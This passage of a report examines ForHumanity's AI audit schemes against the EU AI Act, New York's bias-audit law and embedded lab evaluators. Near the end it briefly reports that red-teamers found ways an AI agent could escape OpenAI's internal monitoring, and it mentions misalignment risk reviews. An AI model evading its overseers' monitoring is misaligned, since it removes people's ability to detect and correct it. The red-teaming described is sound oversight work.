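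But this is weak evidence against the ICO. ForHumanity read the certificates but did not test the products, and it has a rival scheme for the Children's Code. Four of the seven certificates refer to a British code of practice on age checks, and only one of those also mentions the UK GDPR. Another, for the company Yoti, refers to the government's framework for digital identity. The ICO approved criteria for data protection, so flaws in certificates for other standards reveal little about its judgement. The ICO has also approved a separate scheme from the same body for age-appropriate design.

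The review is better evidence that a narrow certificate can mislead the public, a danger that ForHumanity's own certificates share.

### Who checks a high-risk AI system

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

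Some systems need a check by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for this purpose. A provider of biometric identification software can check its own product if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for the Act. If those standards do not exist or the provider does not fully apply them, it must use a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body.

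None of these rules has taken full effect for high-risk systems. The original deadline for most of them was 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products has until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

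| High-risk system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and staff management software | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric identification software | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the product, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

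The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for supervision and conformity assessment. Carrier had predicted in 2024 that companies would not be ready, and the authorities were not ready either.

According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office responsibility for certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays, but the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. The notified body therefore has less reason to please the company than a ForHumanity auditor whose client can choose another firm next year.

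ForHumanity says that notified bodies could use its AI Act schemes. These bodies could certainly use its questions, but they would still have to judge a system by the Act, and passing every ForHumanity criterion would not by itself prove that the system complies.

### Why official standards count for more

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company with only a ForHumanity certificate would have to persuade the authorities that ForHumanity's criteria matched the law and that it had satisfied them.

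The difference comes from the official procedure. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard for the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only then, and *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu) limits it to what the standard covers. ForHumanity's criteria have not gone through this procedure.

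CEN and CENELEC published the first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, in 2026. It sets out how providers should run a quality management system, including how to document their work and control changes to a product. Their announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), claims that the standard "changes everything". When they wrote this in July, the standard did not yet give a presumption of conformity, which requires a reference in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that reference to 14 October. The standard mainly concerns one article of the Act, and a company could have an orderly quality management system and still sell a biased product.

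Much of the rest is unfinished. According to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, the European AI standards committee has published 18 documents and has another 35 in development. The published ones include a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, the kind of specialist Carrier wanted companies to employ. The standard for AI cybersecurity went out for formal comment only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its planned publication date.

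In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to be more open about how the official EU standards for AI are made. ForHumanity's open drafting is an advantage here, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity.

### Hiring software

The AI Act treats software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk. ForHumanity's January 2026 draft divides such software into 14 groups, from job seeking to separation, its term for leaving a job. The group for recruiting and hiring contains 14 types, including résumé scoring, video interviews, personality tests and analysis of applicants' social media.

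An employer first decides which groups its software belongs to, and must then satisfy only the criteria for those groups. The supermarket's résumé software would come under recruiting and hiring. If the chain also used it to choose whom to dismiss, it would have to meet the criteria for separation as well. This grouping makes the scheme more precise than one set of rules for all workplace software, but the auditor has to notice any use that the employer leaves out.

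The list is broader than the law and includes shared documents, writing aids such as Grammarly, and software that helps job seekers improve their résumés. But ForHumanity restricts the scheme to systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, and many of these tools would not qualify.

A more serious problem is that two types of software on the list infer workers' emotions. One, "sentiment supervision", does so from biometric data to measure the mood of a workplace. The other may do so to detect fraud, or if the worker opts in. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, with no exception for consent or fraud detection. The draft only defines types of software, and an auditor might still fail these systems under the detailed criteria, but ForHumanity should have marked them as probably illegal.

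The draft also names an "AI Liability Framework" as one of three sources of legal duties for hiring software. No EU law has that name. The Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. However, a revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

Under the AI Act, the provider of hiring software checks its own system. The employer that uses it does not need a conformity assessment, although it has duties such as assigning trained people to oversee the software. A voluntary ForHumanity audit could give both an outside check that the Act does not require, but neither would get a presumption of conformity. Until December 2027, they would also be paying to prove compliance with high-risk rules that do not yet apply. The GDPR already applies, so the data protection part of the audit would be useful sooner.

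ForHumanity says that if governments do not endorse its criteria, it will seek adoption directly from the market.

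## Use of the schemes and outside assessments

There is little public sign that companies have adopted the schemes. No named client, published certificate or audit report from a completed ForHumanity certification of an AI system has come to light. Some may exist, since a client could pass an audit without advertising it. But Carrier hopes that certificates will help buyers choose between products, which they can do only if buyers see them.

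### Certified people and certified systems

The certificates that ForHumanity visibly awards go to people. It offers them to auditors, to professionals starting out in the field and to executives who want a general knowledge of AI risk. ForHumanity promises on its home page to name individuals who earn certificates, but it lists no certified systems or clients there.

One of these individuals, Wells Ye, became a ForHumanity Certified Auditor in August 2025. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation*, Ye calls the training "the bedrock upon which EmployJoy.ai will be built". EmployJoy.ai is Ye's planned hiring platform, so Ye means to use the training to develop a product. The training may well improve the product, but someone else would have to audit it.

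In a press release for its new Canadian division, ForHumanity (2025) invited anyone to enter the field through free training. It is unclear how many people have qualified as auditors or which firms hold licences to issue certificates. New courses and branches suggest that people want to become auditors, but they are weaker evidence that companies want audits.

Some customers of other schemes are publicly known. In October 2024 the German testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first certificate under CertifAIEd, an ethics scheme run by the engineers' association IEEE. The certificate went to Digicust, an Austrian startup that automates customs clearance, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024). Because CertifAIEd is also voluntary, the lack of a legal requirement cannot fully explain why ForHumanity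 has no visible clients. ForHumanity's all-or-nothing rules may put some companies off.

Companies can also get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The Italian company Almawave received one in July 2025. DNV, the certifier, says in its announcement, *Responsible AI* (2025), that the certificate attests to strict criteria applied "in full compliance with regulations". That claims too much for a management standard, whereas ForHumanity's schemes at least aim to test compliance with a particular law.

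In 2025 BSI, Britain's national standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI says the standard will protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. ForHumanity has long had the same worry, but a certification body can now follow an international standard instead of ForHumanity's rules. BSI both publishes standards and certifies companies, including KPMG Australia, while ForHumanity keeps those roles separate.

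### What officials and researchers have said

ForHumanity's known dealings with governments are mostly submissions it made, such as its letter to NIST and its application to the ICO. Anyone can send a submission, and an agency does not endorse the sender by receiving one.

*ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA)*, a page on an individual's website, describes ForHumanity's criteria for the EU AI Act as "developed in collaboration with CEN/CENELEC JTC 21", the European committee on AI standards. It also says that people consider meeting them "the highest level of EU AI Act compliance". The Act has no such level, and working with the committee would not make the criteria official.

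Researchers have written little about ForHumanity by name. *AI Certification* (Cihon et al., 2021) listed it only as a programme under development. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) cited its audit manual, but this is weak evidence of outside interest because Shea Brown, who co-wrote the second paper, had already written ForHumanity's taxonomy of audits with Carrier.

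Several general criticisms of AI auditing apply to ForHumanity's schemes. Manheim and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing more standards can do harm, because the standards conflict and companies ignore them. They propose a board that would keep auditing methods up to date. ForHumanity already updates its own criteria, but it cannot make anyone follow them, and a company can choose an easier scheme if it wants a certificate to show its customers.

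In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas and colleagues (2024) object that audits and similar checks overlook harm done while a system is being made, such as exploitative labour and heavy energy use. In the supermarket example, people who labelled the training data for low pay would fall outside the target of evaluation. ForHumanity's British scheme does cover the suppliers of AI components, but for data protection rather than working conditions.

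*AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to accountability. Losing a ForHumanity certificate hurts a company only if its customers or regulators care. Carrier proposes making audits compulsory to address this.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. ForHumanity wrote criteria for the law, but neither of the two studies described below reports an auditor using them.

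Under Local Law 144, a bias audit is a set of statistics on race and sex, chiefly the impact ratio. If the supermarket's software advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 54 of 200 women (27%), the impact ratio for women is 27 divided by 30, or 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other laws ban discrimination.

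*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for these reports in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for jobs. They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

The researchers do not conclude from these numbers that employers are widely breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. A company with no report might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The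 researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. Because the students didn't submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

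Employers have a motive to hide bad results. A low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low.

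One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This gives some support to Carrier's belief that companies behave differently when they expect an outside check, although this one did so by avoiding the check.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later gathered 116 bias audits from 44 reports, covering July 2023 to November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's low count, since each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

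The good results were often unreliable too. In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose another 50 people applied to the supermarket without stating their sex, and all 50 were women. If the software rejected them all, it would have advanced 54 of 250 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.39. In general, if a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

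Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula wherever a report gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They admit that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some auditors used artificial data, including random scores from a standard programming function, which cannot show how the software treats people. The law also requires auditors to assess scoring tools by the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer might interview only the top tenth. It also lets employers pool their data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports probably include results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of these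 companies could not tell from its report how the software performed there.

One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published report in which this auditor failed a tool. It may have failed some clients that didn't publish the results, but the public could still learn little from its passes.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors reach a verdict under clear published guidelines, so that ordinary readers can understand the result. That is close to ForHumanity's approach. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York lets auditors or a standards body decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. ForHumanity's schemes would specify what kind of evidence to collect for each criterion, but they would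 not supply missing data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), Eticas, a firm that built software to automate New York's bias audits, also lists the reliability of data among the law's problems.

Null compliance would also affect a voluntary certificate, because the public cannot tell a company that failed from one that never applied unless auditors publish failures. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and having the agency publish all the audits in one place.

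### When nobody enforces the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

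According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed. The department had found one. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

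The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. It is unclear whether Levine will make the hiring law a priority.

The Comptroller's review counts against Carrier's plan to make audits compulsory. New York required audits for a narrow class of software, and more than two years later the responsible agency still could not reliably spot companies that ignored the law, a problem that better audit criteria would not have solved.

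### Investigators inside AI companies

The leading AI developers have begun to let outsiders investigate and publish what they find, without certifying anything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

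OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In an earlier investigation with this kind of access, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes several ways an agent could escape monitoring. The researchers also learned that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

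A ForHumanity auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring system and that staff followed its procedures. The auditor would probably have missed the escape routes unless a criterion required someone to attack the system. The unmonitored training runs would have been easier to catch if someone had thought beforehand to write a rule that a company SHALL monitor every run, because an auditor can check compliance with that rule by asking a yes-or-no question.

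Investigators can also give a mixed verdict, which a simple pass or fail cannot express. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

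Fixed criteria, on the other hand, can expose ordinary failings that an investigator looking for dangerous behaviour might never check for. A company may have failed to tell job applicants about its software, ignored requests to delete their data, or kept no record of why it accepted a risk. An auditor has to check every criterion. Using the same criteria for every company also makes it easier to compare them, as long as the criteria don't let each company set its own limits. A company that fails the audit loses the right to display the mark, whereas one that receives a critical report can respond publicly without changing anything.

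Both approaches depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give these evaluators access and negotiated the terms, much as a ForHumanity auditee hires its own certification body.

### The shortage of auditors

Veronica Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (November 2026) describes how hard it is to find people for this work. Anyone able to find a hole in OpenAI's monitoring could probably get a job at an AI company. Even METR's unusually close access to Anthropic involves only six people.

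The skills needed to use ForHumanity's checklists are less rare, and its free courses could train many more people. This makes its approach better suited to the thousands of employers that use hiring software, few of which could attract a team from METR. But judging whether a company's evidence is good enough is a different skill from passing a closed-book exam, and auditors learn it partly by doing audits.

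New York's law created only a little work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. Newly trained ForHumanity auditors could gain the same experience only if companies hired them.
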